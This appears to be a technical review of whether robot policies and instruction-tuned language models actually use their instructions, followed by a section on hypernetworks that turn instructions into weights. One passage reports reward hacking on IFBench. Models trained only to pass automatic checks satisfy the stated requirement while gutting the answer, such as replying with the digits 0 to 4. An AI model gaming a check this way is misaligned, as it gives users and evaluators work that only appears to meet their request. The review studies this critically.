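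But when they changed only the object's name, they found no significant difference in where π0.5's arm ended up, including in 180 episodes from the Goal suite. The two results are consistent if the policy responds to a familiar instruction as a whole, like a label, rather than to the object's name within it.

### When the instruction and the scene disagree

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* estimates how much LIBERO scenes reveal about their tasks, using a classifier that predicts the instruction from one random frame of a demonstration. The remaining uncertainty about the instruction, H(I | X), was 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ for LIBERO and 0.072 for a more varied set of pick-and-place tasks. Both figures probably understate the uncertainty when the robot has to choose a task, because a frame from the middle of a demonstration may show the gripper already holding the object. The robot has to choose before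 then, just as a language model has to choose a task before it writes its first token.

The same work reports results for three policies, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, when the instruction changed but the Object scenes stayed the same. They succeeded in 90–98% of trials with paraphrased instructions, but in 0–1% with an instruction to handle a different object. A model with low wording sensitivity and low instruction reliance would show this pattern. Success rates don't show which object the robots went for, but Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5 usually persisted with the old object, which suggests why the policies failed.

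To keep the policy from ignoring the instruction, *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* first trains a movement generator on images, freezes it, and then trains extra layers that bring in the instruction. On the varied pick-and-place tasks, this policy succeeded in 84% of trials with familiar objects, against 48% for π0.5, although it also used a separate pretrained grasping model. On LIBERO with changed instructions, its success rate was only 10%. Training in stages did not make up for data in which the scene nearly always predicts the instruction.

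Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, tested this conflict by keeping the instruction fixed and changing the image. They trained a policy on short movements with instructions such as "move upward to approach the target", then checked whether its predicted movement matched the instructed direction. Each condition had 100 cases, and choosing a direction at random would score 50%.

| Image given with the instruction | Movement in the instructed direction |
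|---|---|
| The original image | 98% |
| No image | 63% |
| Another image from the same scene | 66% |
| An image from a movement in the opposite direction | 35% |

With the original image, the policy appeared to follow instructions almost perfectly, but most of that agreement depended on the image. When the image and instruction conflicted, the policy moved against the instruction about two-thirds of the time. The instruction still had some influence, since a policy driven entirely by the image should have scored close to zero in the last condition. Following the image can also be reasonable, because "move upward to approach the target" makes little sense if the target is below the gripper.

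Lin and colleagues then cut existing demonstrations into 33,116 short movements and pretrained a policy on them without images, so that its only inputs were the instruction and the robot's own position. They then trained it on full demonstrations with images and tested it on a real arm in three tasks where the scene didn't show which target was meant: pressing one of four buttons, placing a book in one of three shelf positions, and placing a drink in one of nine cells.

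Average success was 38.3% without pretraining, 48.3% after pretraining on the same movements with images, and 81.7% after pretraining without them. Each figure comes from 60 trials, but the gap between pretraining with and without images is large enough to take seriously. On LIBERO, where scores were already high, pretraining without images beat pretraining with them by less than one percentage point.

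### What carries over to text

LIBERO suggests that ordinary training can teach a model to use instructions if enough inputs appear with several different tasks. This should apply to language models too, because it depends on the data. The LIBERO results are also a reason to report scores separately for inputs that reveal their task and inputs that don't, since an average over the four suites would have made the instruction-free policy look far more capable than it was on the Goal suite.

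The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. A LIBERO suite has ten instructions, while Super-NaturalInstructions has definitions for 1,616 tasks. Lin and colleagues note that image tokens often outnumber instruction tokens by ten or a hundred to one in robot policies. A written task definition can be as long as the text it applies to, and it may list the permitted answers, which a model can't always guess from the input.

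Training a policy to control a robot can damage the language ability it inherits. In Lian and colleagues' examples, their ordinary policy answered plain text questions with gibberish after this training. Its movement component also had to learn from demonstrations how instructions relate to actions. An instruction-tuned language model, by contrast, still produces text, as it did in pretraining.

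## Do instruction-tuned language models read their instructions?

The first instruction-tuned language models used only part of their instructions. In tests from 2021 to 2023, they used the permitted answers and the general type of task, but often not the description of what to judge. The best models of 2025 and 2026 usually follow an instruction, even when it conflicts with their default behavior. They still fail to meet many specific requirements, especially when several apply at once.

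### Deleting parts of the instruction in training

Kung and Peng (2023) tested which parts of an instruction contribute to a model's score by training and testing T5-Large (770 million parameters) with those parts deleted from every example. They used the English tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions. They reduced each definition to a list of the permitted labels for classification tasks, and deleted the definition for tasks with free-form answers. The model scored almost as well as one trained and tested on full definitions.

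This doesn't show that the model never used the rest of the definition, because each prompt also contained two worked examples that could supply the same information.

Altering the training data also doesn't reliably show what the finished model uses. In a second experiment, Kung and Peng trained a model on prompts whose worked example gave a wrong answer in the right form. With up to 50 training items per task, this model did almost as well as one trained with correct examples. But its score fell when they put wrong examples into the test prompts, so the finished model was using the examples.

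The model that nearly tied with random guessing in Kung and Peng's study had trained on only one item per task. With 200 items per task, accuracy rose from 43% to 52%. T0, a model trained on P3, seemed to do worse than guessing, at 34%, because over a third of its answers were not permitted labels. When Kung and Peng restricted it to the permitted labels, it got 51% right. Both models could therefore beat random guessing, but by less than ten points.

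Kung and Peng repeated the main experiment with LLaMA-7B, which has nine times as many parameters. It got 59.2% of classification answers right after training on full definitions and 56.6% after training on labels alone. They also tested Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA already tuned on 52,000 instructions, without training it further, so the instructions were shortened only at test time. Its classification accuracy fell from 45.1% to 41.7%, but its ROUGE-L score on free-form tasks fell further, from 44.4 to 34.8. Alpaca evidently got information from the free-form task definitions that the one worked example in the prompt did not supply.

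In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin and colleagues broke the definitions down more finely. They sorted the text into eight kinds of content, such as descriptions of the input, lists of labels and explanations of what the labels mean. They then retrained three models with some of this content missing, again with two worked examples in every prompt. These are the ROUGE-L scores on 76 tasks that they held out from training:

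| Definition used in training and testing | BART-Large (0.4 billion parameters) | T5-Large (0.77 billion) | T5-XL (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full definition | 40.2 | 47.6 | 53.6 |
| Without descriptions of the input | 39.8 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Without any label information | 37.0 | 43.6 | 43.9 |
| Full definition with its words shuffled | 39.7 | 45.3 | 48.6 |
| Only the task's category, domain, reasoning type and labels | 40.5 | 46.8 | 53.2 |
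| No definition | 38.6 | 43.6 | 44.3 |

Including the definition raised BART-Large's score by 1.5 points, T5-Large's by 4.0 and T5-XL's by 9.4, so the gain grew with model size. BART-Large hardly used the definition. On classification tasks, it scored 48.9 with full definitions, which is lower than the 53.4 from picking labels at random.

Shuffling the words in the definitions removed about five of the nine points T5-XL had gained from them, so roughly half of the gain depended on word order. The rest came from having those words in the prompt in any order.

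A short form stating the task's category, domain, reasoning type and labels worked about as well as a full definition. This fits the idea that a model can use its instruction to identify a familiar kind of task. The 76 test tasks came from the original training collection, so many of them probably were of familiar kinds.

Yin and colleagues also found evidence of closer reading. Many tasks share labels such as "yes" and "no", whose meanings depend on the task. When a task's labels had already appeared in training, deleting the list of labels made no difference, but deleting the explanation of what they meant lowered scores by 13.2 points. For tasks with new labels, deleting the list lowered scores by 15.9 points and deleting the explanation lowered them by 6.1. The models used the explanation, and they used it most when a familiar label could have had several meanings.

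Kung and Peng's main model may have been too small to show this. Deleting the explanations lowered T5-Large's classification score by 2.8 points and the larger T5-XL's by 9.5.

Yin and colleagues also deleted phrases from the test definitions, keeping each deletion that didn't lower the score. They removed about 60% of the text, and T5-XL's score rose by around three points. Some of that rise may come from choosing deletions by their effect on the score, but T5-XL didn't need most of the words.

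### Irrelevant, misleading and unfamiliar instructions

In 2021, Webson and Pavlick varied the instructions they gave to already trained models. They tested T5 and T0, with 11 billion parameters each, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, on natural language inference. Webson and colleagues recount that the models did about as well with irrelevant or misleading instructions as with proper ones, though they did worse with no instruction. Webson and Pavlick concluded that the models might not be using instructions as people do.

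Their argument assumed that people would do badly with an irrelevant instruction. But in Webson and colleagues' 2023 experiment, people given such an instruction inferred the task, as models do.

Misleading instructions gave a different result. Each participant answered only one item, so nobody could learn from earlier items what the experimenters wanted. People generally did the task that the instruction named. T0++ and Flan-T5, two instruction-tuned models with 11 billion parameters, tended to do inference anyway, as did GPT-3.5 to a lesser extent.

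One of the misleading instructions was to say whether two sentences had the same meaning, and the correct answer was always the opposite of the answer to the inference question. People scored 0 on inference, so they had answered the question about meaning every time. Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.6, and T0++ and GPT-4 scored 1. Across all ten misleading instructions, however, GPT-4 was closer to people than the other models, though results varied widely between instructions. Each instruction came with only five sentence pairs, so the score for any one instruction is rough.

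T0's developers deliberately left inference tasks out of its instruction tuning, so its tendency to keep doing inference can't come from training on that task with instructions. It may come from pretraining, or from training on other yes-or-no questions about pairs of sentences.

Misleading instructions are more informative than irrelevant ones. Suppose two models each answer any question they attempt correctly 80% of the time. One does whatever task the instruction names, or inference if it names none, while the other always does inference. After an irrelevant remark, both score 80% on inference, so the results don't distinguish them. After an instruction to do a different task with the opposite answer, the first model scores only 20% on inference, while the second still scores 80%. Contradiction and swap tests have the same advantage.

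In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) tested whether models perform worse with instructions that were not in their training data. They asked 36 graduate students in language processing to write instructions for tasks from two benchmarks, and compared these with instructions from the models' training collections. Average accuracy with the new instructions was 2.2 points lower for the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, 2.8 points lower for T0++ and 5.2 points lower for Alpaca-13B. The gap did not shrink with size in Flan-T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters.

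Those drops measure sensitivity to wording, since the new instructions meant the same thing as the old ones. In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues also changed the meaning. They tested the largest Flan-T5 on seven datasets, using a familiar instruction from a different task that required the same form of answer. The model scored higher on average with this wrong instruction than with correct but unfamiliar ones.

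A high score in this experiment means that the model did the original task despite the wrong instruction. The inputs may have helped, because a question with its answer options often reveals what to do. But that doesn't explain why a correct description of the task lowered the score. This model's score depended more on how familiar the instruction was than on what it meant. The model had high wording sensitivity and low instruction reliance, like Model C in the French review example.

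### How much of the ability comes from pretraining

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, on 1,030 responses with every instruction blanked out. A language-model judge compared their answers to new instructions with those of models tuned with the instructions included. The models trained on responses alone won about 43% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality. Without fine-tuning, Llama won 2.4% and OLMo 4.7%.

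Some responses begin by restating the request, so a model might have learned the connection between requests and responses from the responses themselves. Hewitt and colleagues estimated that slightly under 10% of responses do this. They removed most of the restatements and trained OLMo again, and its win rate stayed at 43%.

If fine-tuning didn't teach these models to match responses to instructions, they probably learned it in pretraining. To check, Hewitt and colleagues took pairs of instructions and measured how often a model gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than the response to the other instruction. Llama did so 80.4% of the time before instruction tuning and 77.4% after. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%.

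An untuned model would not normally write a response after an instruction, whether or not the response fits. After "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", it may assign a higher probability to a similar request for cake than to any recipe. Fine-tuning on responses makes responses in general more probable, and the model's existing knowledge then favours the one that fits the instruction.

Much cruder changes had a similar effect. After training only on poems, Llama won 22.9% of comparisons on general instructions. Hewitt and colleagues also combined the untuned Llama with three hand-written rules, which gradually raised the probability of ending the answer, penalised repetition and adjusted the probabilities of 15 words. This version won 24.4%, although none of the rules describes how an instruction relates to its response. Training on chess games didn't help, and the resulting model won only 2.1%.

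These results offer another explanation for Kung and Peng's finding. If a pretrained model can already use task descriptions, removing them from its fine-tuning data may do little damage, and the fine-tuned model can still use the instructions it is given. Testing whether it does requires changing those instructions after fine-tuning.

However, the ranking test is easy. A model can rank a tiramisu recipe above advice on writing a letter just by matching the subject of the request. Pretraining could teach a model to do this without teaching it to tell "list three causes" from "list three effects", and T0++ and Flan-T5 often failed to make this kind of distinction.

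### Instructions that go against a model's habits

Newer tests give models instructions that conflict with what training has made them likely to do. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 such prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. In one, the model must give ten pieces of advice without using paragraphs or lists. In another, it must answer ten easy questions and get only five right. A language model marked the answers, and it agreed with human experts 98% of the time after the researchers tuned its marking prompts.

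The table shows English scores for seven of the models and three of the eight prompt types. A "thinking" model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Model | All eight types | A set number of wrong answers | Code without comments | Questions with no correct option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high effort | 75.7 | 78.9 | 82.9 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 73.7 | 75.3 | 83.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | 67.2 | 90.3 | 80.1 | 29.6 |
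| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 54.2 | 58.4 | 79.7 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 30.8 | 82.9 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, non-thinking | 40.3 | 21.9 | 85.4 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.4 | 0.0 | 72.0 | 17.8 |

Asking for a set number of wrong answers is a better test than the contradiction tests in which any wrong answer counts as compliance, because a model that answers carelessly is unlikely to get exactly five out of ten right. Claude 4 Opus succeeded at this kind of task about nine times in ten, which it couldn't have done without using the instruction.

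The low scores are harder to interpret, because these models were not ignoring instructions in general. DeepSeek-V3.1 never succeeded at this task in English, but it left comments out of its code 72% of the time. The non-thinking Qwen3 did slightly better than the thinking version at leaving out comments, but far worse at giving wrong answers. Giving exactly five wrong answers takes some planning, and a model that doesn't write out its reasoning has little opportunity to plan.

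The last column measures whether a model points out a mistake in the question when nothing in the prompt asks it to, which isn't instruction following. In one question, two workshops make 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model must choose how many they make in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. Pointing out the mistake may be desirable, but a model that picks the nearest option hasn't disobeyed any instruction. Questions like this lower the overall scores, particularly for Claude 4 Opus and the thinking version of Qwen3.

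By March 2026, the best scores had risen a little. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) gives 80.6 for Gemini 3 Pro, 80.3 for Seed1.8, 78.9 for GPT-5 and 70.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 2023, T0++ often did the usual task regardless of the instruction. The leading models no longer do this, but it was still common among models that answered without reasoning first, at least for some kinds of instruction.

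### Does the instruction change what the model does?

A model can fail an instruction because the instruction had no effect or because the model followed it imperfectly. Suppose a user asks for an explanation containing exactly five numbers, and without that requirement the model would have used twenty. If it still uses twenty, the requirement had no effect. If it uses six, the requirement influenced the answer, but the model didn't quite meet it. An automatic check fails both answers. To tell them apart, researchers need to know what the model would have done without the requirement.

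In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) collected this information for coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands. They gave 12 models 60 programming jobs, each with 25 to 35 rules on topics such as code style, workflow and tool use. They also ran jobs with a rule withheld to see what agents did by default. Where these runs didn't make the default clear, they classified the rule by judgement.

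The models complied with 72.1–85.9% of all rules, and with 66.1–78.6% of the rules that went against the usual default. If the models had not used those rules, they should have broken most of them, so the rules changed their behaviour in a large majority of cases. This estimate is approximate, because a rule that opposes the default of most models may match the default of one of them.

Huang and colleagues found that all 12 models complied less with rules that opposed the default than with the full set of rules, by 3.6 to 7.4 points. This understates the difference between the opposing rules and the rest, because the full set includes the opposing rules, which account for 52% of the verdicts. The average gap of 5.8 points therefore implies that compliance with the remaining rules was about 12 points higher (5.8 ÷ 0.48). Some of that extra compliance is coincidence, since an agent can satisfy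 a rule that matches its habits without reading it.

Where a rule appears also matters. In a smaller experiment on nine models, Huang and colleagues put conflicting rules in different places and then swapped them, so that neither rule had a built-in advantage. Agents tended to follow rules from the system prompt, the project's files or the user over those in tool and skill descriptions. How far down the prompt a rule appeared didn't explain this order.

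Recording agents' actions also lets researchers check whether the agents followed instructions about method. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to read each file individually. The final text may be the same whether or not the agent did so, so a test that examines only the text can miss the difference.

### Meeting several requirements at once

Most benchmarks of instruction following use requirements that a short program can check. The best known, IFEval, has 25 types of requirement, such as a length limit or a required keyword. Models with as few as 2 billion parameters now score above 80% on it. To test whether this ability extends to new requirements, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, wrote 58 more types for their benchmark, IFBench. One is to write two statements for every question in the response. GPT-4.1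 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench.

Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, meaning that models had learned to follow the 25 familiar types of requirement but not such requirements in general. But they also chose the new types to be challenging, so part of the difference is probably due to difficulty.

One of their training experiments separates the two explanations better. They trained a model on limits such as "at most N sentences" with N between 20 and 40, then tested it with N between 1 and 20. It did consistently worse than a model trained with N between 1 and 20. Both models were trained on the same type of requirement, so the first had not fully learned to apply whatever number the instruction contained.

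IFBench scores have since risen sharply. In November 2026, Grok 4.3 led Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, both with 82.9%. These scores are strong evidence that models can meet a much wider range of requirements than in 2025, but weaker evidence about new requirements, because IFBench's 58 requirement types had been public for more than a year.

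A model can also score well on IFBench while answering the underlying request badly. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) scored IFBench answers both on whether they met the added requirement and on how well they answered the underlying request. Models that scored higher on the requirement tended to score lower on the answer. When DeepSeek V4 Pro received one request on its own, it gave an explanation rated 9.33 out of 10. When the request also required it to include exactly five numbers, it replied with little more than the digits 0 to 4. That reply passes IFBench's check, but the judges gave it 2 out of 10.

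Some loss of quality is unavoidable, since a recipe that never repeats a word will probably be bad. But a proper explanation could easily include five numbers. Yoon and colleagues link the problem to training that rewards a model only for passing the check. When they trained five small models this way, the share of requirements met rose from 27% to 45%, but average answer quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

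This is almost the reverse of the failure in Webson and colleagues' experiment, where T0++ did the task that the input suggested and ignored the words of the instruction. DeepSeek V4 Pro followed one clause of the instruction exactly but ignored the task. Both models used only part of the text that should have determined their answers.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, made requirements harder to meet by spreading up to three of them over a conversation of four to ten user turns. They took the requirements from IFBench and kept a conversation only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 met all its requirements in at least one of eight attempts. A model succeeded if its final answer satisfied every requirement. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 14 models, succeeding in 48.4% of conversations, and the average was 25.1%.

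The models succeeded less often when they had more requirements to meet. With three, most models' success rate was about a third of their rate with one. Forgetting earlier instructions doesn't seem to be the cause, since the models broke requirements from the start of a conversation no more often than recent ones, and longer conversations were no harder than shorter ones.

Xu, Chen and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in satisfying several requirements at once. But the success rate would fall even if the requirements didn't interfere with one another. A model that meets each requirement 41% of the time, independently of the others, would meet three together only 7% of the time (0.41³). A third of 41% is about 14%, twice as high. The filter may explain the difference, since it removed conversations whose requirements were hard to combine. Either way, the low scores could come largely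 from difficulty with individual requirements.

Qwen3.5 27B met all the requirements in 37.6% of conversations when it reasoned first, up from 22.3% when it answered directly. The instructions were the same both times, so many of its direct answers failed even though the model had the information and was able to act on it. Models like this one need to carry out instructions more reliably as well as consult them more often.

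## How can a network turn an instruction into weights?

An ordinary instruction-tuned model receives the instruction as text and uses the same weights for every task. With a hypernetwork, the instruction can change the main model's weights, so the model differs slightly for each task before it receives any input.

### The common scheme

Training on one example takes five steps:

1. An encoder turns the instruction, I, into one or more vectors.
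2. A generator turns these vectors into a weight change, h(I).
3. The main model's weights, θ, become θ + h(I).
4. With these weights, the main model processes the input and assigns a probability to the correct output.
5. Backpropagation carries the loss back through the main model to the generated weights, and from there into the hypernetwork's own weights, φ.

The last step is an application of the chain rule:

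∂L/∂φ = ∂L/∂h(I) × ∂h(I)/∂φ

The factor ∂L/∂h(I) is the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use to change the main model's weights directly. The other factor converts this gradient into a change to the hypernetwork, so that the same instruction produces better weights next time. Training the hypernetwork this way doesn't require knowing in advance which weights suit a task.

The hypernetwork uses the same φ for every instruction, so it can also produce weights for an instruction that was not in its training data. An unseen task needs no further training, though the weights may not suit it.

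The main difficulty is the size of the output. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, has 16.8 million entries. If a hypernetwork computed each entry separately from a vector of 512 numbers, its last layer would need 8.6 billion weights to generate this one matrix, which is more than a 7-billion-parameter model has in total.

The usual solution is to generate a LoRA. As *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) explains, a LoRA of rank r reduces the number of generated values for a matrix from d_out × d_in to r(d_in + d_out). At rank 8, the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, which is 256 times fewer. This limits what the instruction can change. The matrix A reduces each incoming vector to eight numbers, and B turns them into a change in the output, so for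 a given instruction that change is always a combination of the same eight directions.

Ye and Ren's *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) applied the scheme to general text tasks with a system called Hypter. Deb and colleagues developed their version in 2022, at about the same time as Ivison and colleagues. *Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) generated LoRAs from short task descriptions, and *SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generated them from whole passages of text.

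| Design | What the hypernetwork generates | What stays frozen while it trains | Does the main model also get the instruction as text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypter, by Ye and Ren | An adapter for each layer | The main model | Yes |
| Deb and colleagues | A change to the decoder's weights | Each network in turn | Yes |
| HINT, by Ivison and colleagues | Adapters and prefixes | Nothing | Usually not, but the decoder gets an encoded copy |
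| Text-to-LoRA, by Charakorn and colleagues | LoRA matrices | The main model | Apparently not |
| SHINE, by Liu and colleagues | LoRA matrices | The main model | No, but the text is a passage and not an instruction |

### Hypter: adapters for a model that is already trained

Ye and Ren worked mainly with ZEST, a dataset in which each task description is a question, such as "Are mountain bikes allowed at this national park?" The inputs for that task are twenty paragraphs about different parks. Ye and Ren worried that a model fine-tuned on such data learns from one example at a time and never has to treat a task as a whole.

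Ye and Ren first fine-tune BART, a pretrained encoder-decoder model, on the task description and input together. This is ordinary instruction tuning, and the resulting model is also their baseline. They then freeze it and train the hypernetwork. At each step they pick a task, generate adapters from its description, insert them into BART and measure the loss on a few of that task's examples. BART still receives the description as text in front of every input.

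Each layer gets one adapter, placed after the attention module. The adapter reduces a vector to a few numbers, applies a nonlinear function and expands the result back to the vector's original size. Ye and Ren tried widths of 4, 8, 16 and 32 for the narrow part. In BART-Large, whose vectors have 1,024 entries, an adapter of width 32 has about 67,000 weights.

Ye and Ren describe the second stage as learning at the level of tasks. The loss is still summed over individual examples, but the adapters depend only on the task description, so the same adapters have to work for every example in the task. The hypernetwork can't adjust them to fit one awkward paragraph without affecting the others.

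Freezing BART preserves its general abilities but limits what the hypernetwork can learn. By the second stage, BART has already learned whatever ordinary instruction tuning on the same data could teach it, so the hypernetwork learns only from the remaining errors.

### Deb and colleagues: a gated change of rank two

Deb and colleagues also used BART, once as the main model and once inside the hypernetwork. They started from a network that other researchers had built to edit single facts in a language model, and gave it instructions to encode instead of facts. These are their four equations for a task τ with instruction I_τ:

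(1) h_τ(n) = HNetLM(ψ; I_τ, d_n)

(2) αₙ, βₙ, γₙ, δₙ, ηₙ ← HNetFFₙ(πₙ; h_τ(n))

(3) Δθ_τ = σ(η) · (σ′(α)γᵀ + σ′(β)δᵀ)

(4) θ_τ = Θ₀ + Δθ_τ

In equation (1), the hypernetwork's encoder processes the instruction. Its decoder receives the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on (written d_n) instead of words, and produces one hidden state for each layer n that the hypernetwork will change. The encoder and decoder have weights ψ. In equation (2), a small feed-forward layer with weights πₙ turns each hidden state into four vectors and a gate, η.

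Equation (3) defines the weight change. In it, σ is the sigmoid, which maps a number to between 0 and 1, and σ′ is the softmax, which turns a vector into positive numbers that add up to 1. (The prime does not mean a derivative.) Equation (4) adds the change to the main model's weights, Θ₀.

A column vector times a row vector is called an outer product, and it gives a whole matrix. For example, if σ′(α) is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and γ is (1, −2), the product is

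| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.7 | −1.4 |
| Row 2 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Row 3 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

Every row is a multiple of γ, so the matrix has rank one. Adding the other outer product, σ′(β)δᵀ, makes every row a combination of γ and δ, so the rank is at most two, however large the matrix. The gate only scales the result, so it can't raise the rank. The instruction has almost no effect when σ(η) is near 0 and its full effect when σ(η) is near 1.

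This makes the change very close to a LoRA of rank two, with the gate controlling its size. In BART-Base, where vectors have 768 entries, a square matrix has 589,824 weights, while the four vectors and the gate supply 3,073 numbers. Rank two tightly limits the change to one matrix, but the hypernetwork changes every layer of the decoder. The main model also trains alongside it and can learn to respond strongly to small changes.

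The fact-editing network also used the gradient of the main model's loss. Deb and colleagues left this out because computing it requires the correct answer, which isn't available for an unseen task. They also replaced the earlier design's single hidden state with one per layer, which raised ROUGE-2, a score for shared word pairs, from 11.9 to 12.8 out of 100. The evidence for their choice to change the decoder is much weaker, since changing only the encoder scored 12.7 and changing both scored 12.8.

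Deb and colleagues tried freezing the main model, as Ye and Ren had done, but got their best scores when they trained it fully. Updating both networks at every step was unstable unless they used a low learning rate, and it took twice as much memory. So they alternated, freezing the main model for a few steps while the hypernetwork learned, then freezing the hypernetwork while the main model learned. They also expected that freezing the main model would make the hypernetwork learn patterns specific to each instruction.

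Switching between the hypernetwork and the main model every ten steps worked best, but only slightly. Across seven schedules, from one step to a hundred, ROUGE-2 ranged from 12.3 to 12.8, and updating both networks together gave 12.7. Differences this small could easily be noise, so saving memory is a better reason to alternate than the scores are. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix describes a slightly different schedule, in which the hypernetwork learns on only one step in every k and the main model learns on the rest.

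The same pseudocode, Algorithm 2, computes the loss by applying the adapted model to the instruction, input and output together. The main model therefore receives the instruction twice, once as weights and once as text.

Because each task has its own weights, Deb and colleagues fill every training batch with examples from one task. This lowers the scores somewhat but makes training much faster. They also combine the hypernetwork with MAML, the method that learns good starting weights. MAML trains copies of both networks for a few steps on some tasks, alternating between the two, and then adjusts the starting weights to lower the copies' loss on different tasks. An unseen task comes with no labelled examples, so here MAML can improve only the starting weights.

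### HINT: generating a matrix by columns

Ivison and colleagues designed HINT to save computation. When n inputs, each i tokens long, share an instruction of t tokens, a model that receives the instruction with every input processes n(t + i) tokens. HINT encodes the instruction once, so it processes about t + ni. With 100 inputs of 100 tokens and an instruction of 100 tokens, HINT processes about 10,100 tokens instead of 20,000. However, training takes more computation than usual because the hypernetwork has to generate new weights for every batch.

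HINT's adapters are much wider than Hypter's, with a bottleneck of 512. They sit beside each feed-forward layer and add their output to it:

x = FFN(x) + f₁(GELU(f₂(x)))

Here f₂ projects the vector down to 512 numbers, GELU is a nonlinear function, and f₁ projects back up. In a model of width 2,048, each of the two projection matrices has about a million entries. A naive generator that produced one of them from a single vector of 2,048 numbers would need an output layer with

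2,048 × 2,048 × 512 ≈ 2.1 billion weights.

HINT instead generates the matrix one column at a time. It has a learned embedding for each of the 512 columns. Each embedding attends to the encoded instruction and collects the information relevant to its own column, and a small network then turns the result into 2,048 numbers. All the columns share this network, so its output layer needs only

2,048 × 2,048 ≈ 4.2 million weights.

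A LoRA reduces how many numbers the hypernetwork has to output, while column-wise generation reduces the size of its output layer. HINT still outputs every entry of its adapter matrices, but it generates them one column at a time, reusing the same output layer 512 times for each matrix. It also uses that layer for the adapters at every depth of the main model, with separate embeddings to distinguish them.

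HINT also generates prefixes. A prefix is a short run of vectors (30 in HINT) that the model attends to in every layer as if they came from earlier text. It is like a weight in that it stays fixed for a task, but it affects attention as extra words would.

Ivison and colleagues also join the encoded instruction, which has a vector for each token, to the encoded input before the decoder starts writing. They call this instruction fusion. On Super-NaturalInstructions, the main model's encoder processes the input without the instruction, but its decoder can attend to both. The instruction can therefore affect the answer in two ways, through the generated weights and through the decoder's attention.

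On P3, where the prompt often surrounds the input, Ivison and colleagues tested two arrangements. In one, the main model receives the full prompt as text and the hypernetwork receives the template with the input removed. In the other, the main model receives only the input as text.

HINT trains all of its weights, and its hypernetwork shares an encoder with the main model, T5. An update that improves the encoding of instructions therefore also changes how the model encodes inputs. Before instruction tuning, Ivison and colleagues pretrain the whole system for up to 10,000 steps on ordinary web text. They cut each passage into three pieces, give the first to the hypernetwork and the second to the main model, and train the system to predict the third. The pieces stand in for an instruction, an input and an output. The resemblance is loose, because the second piece leads directly into the third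 and often makes it fairly predictable without the first.

*From Instance Training to Instruction Learning* (2024) keeps this pretraining but generates LoRAs. It also trains a LoRA in the ordinary way for each of 60 task types in Super-NaturalInstructions and 36 in P3, and uses these to guide the generated weights.

### Text-to-LoRA: an adapter from a description

Charakorn and colleagues, at the Tokyo company Sakana AI, leave the main model completely unchanged and train only the hypernetwork. According to *LoRA Adapters On Tap*, a summary of their work, a separate pretrained model first condenses the task description into an embedding. The hypernetwork combines this with embeddings that specify which part of the main model to adapt. *Don't Retrain, Remix* (2026), which rebuilt the system for comparison with its own, writes this step as

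z = T([h; E_layer; E_module; E_role])

where h is the vector that describes the task. The other three embeddings identify the layer, the kind of matrix within that layer, and whether the network should produce A or B. The network T turns all four into a vector z, and a final layer turns z into the entries of the requested matrix. One small network can produce every part of the adapter this way, because each request asks for a different part.

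The blogger chanmuzi says a complete adapter for the main model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, has 3.4 million numbers. It covers two matrices in each layer, the query and value projections of the attention module. At rank 8, the adapter needs 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers for the query matrix, which is 4,096 by 4,096. It needs 8 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 40,960 for the value matrix, which has only 1,024 outputs. Over 32 layers, the total is 3.4 million, which matches chanmuzi's figure.

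Most of the hypernetwork's own parameters are in its output layer, so Charakorn and colleagues built three versions that output different numbers of weights at once. The versions have 55, 34 and 5 million parameters, according to The Decoder's *new method adapts language models without training*.

| Version | Output of one request | Numbers per request for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix | Requests for the whole adapter |
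|---|---|---|---|
| Large | A and B together | 65,536 | 64 |
| Medium | A or B | 32,768 | 128 |
| Small | One row of A or one column of B | 4,096 | 1,024 |

The requests are independent, so the hypernetwork can process them all in one batch. The small version uses nearly the same method as HINT's columns and has 5 million parameters, not many more than the adapter it generates.

There are two ways to train the hypernetwork. The first trains it to copy existing LoRAs by minimising the difference between the generated weights and the originals, which doesn't require running the main model. The second is the common scheme, in which the hypernetwork inserts its LoRA into the main model and learns from the loss on the output. The version that *LoRA Adapters On Tap* describes used 479 training tasks with 128 examples each, taken from Super-NaturalInstructions according to The Decoder.

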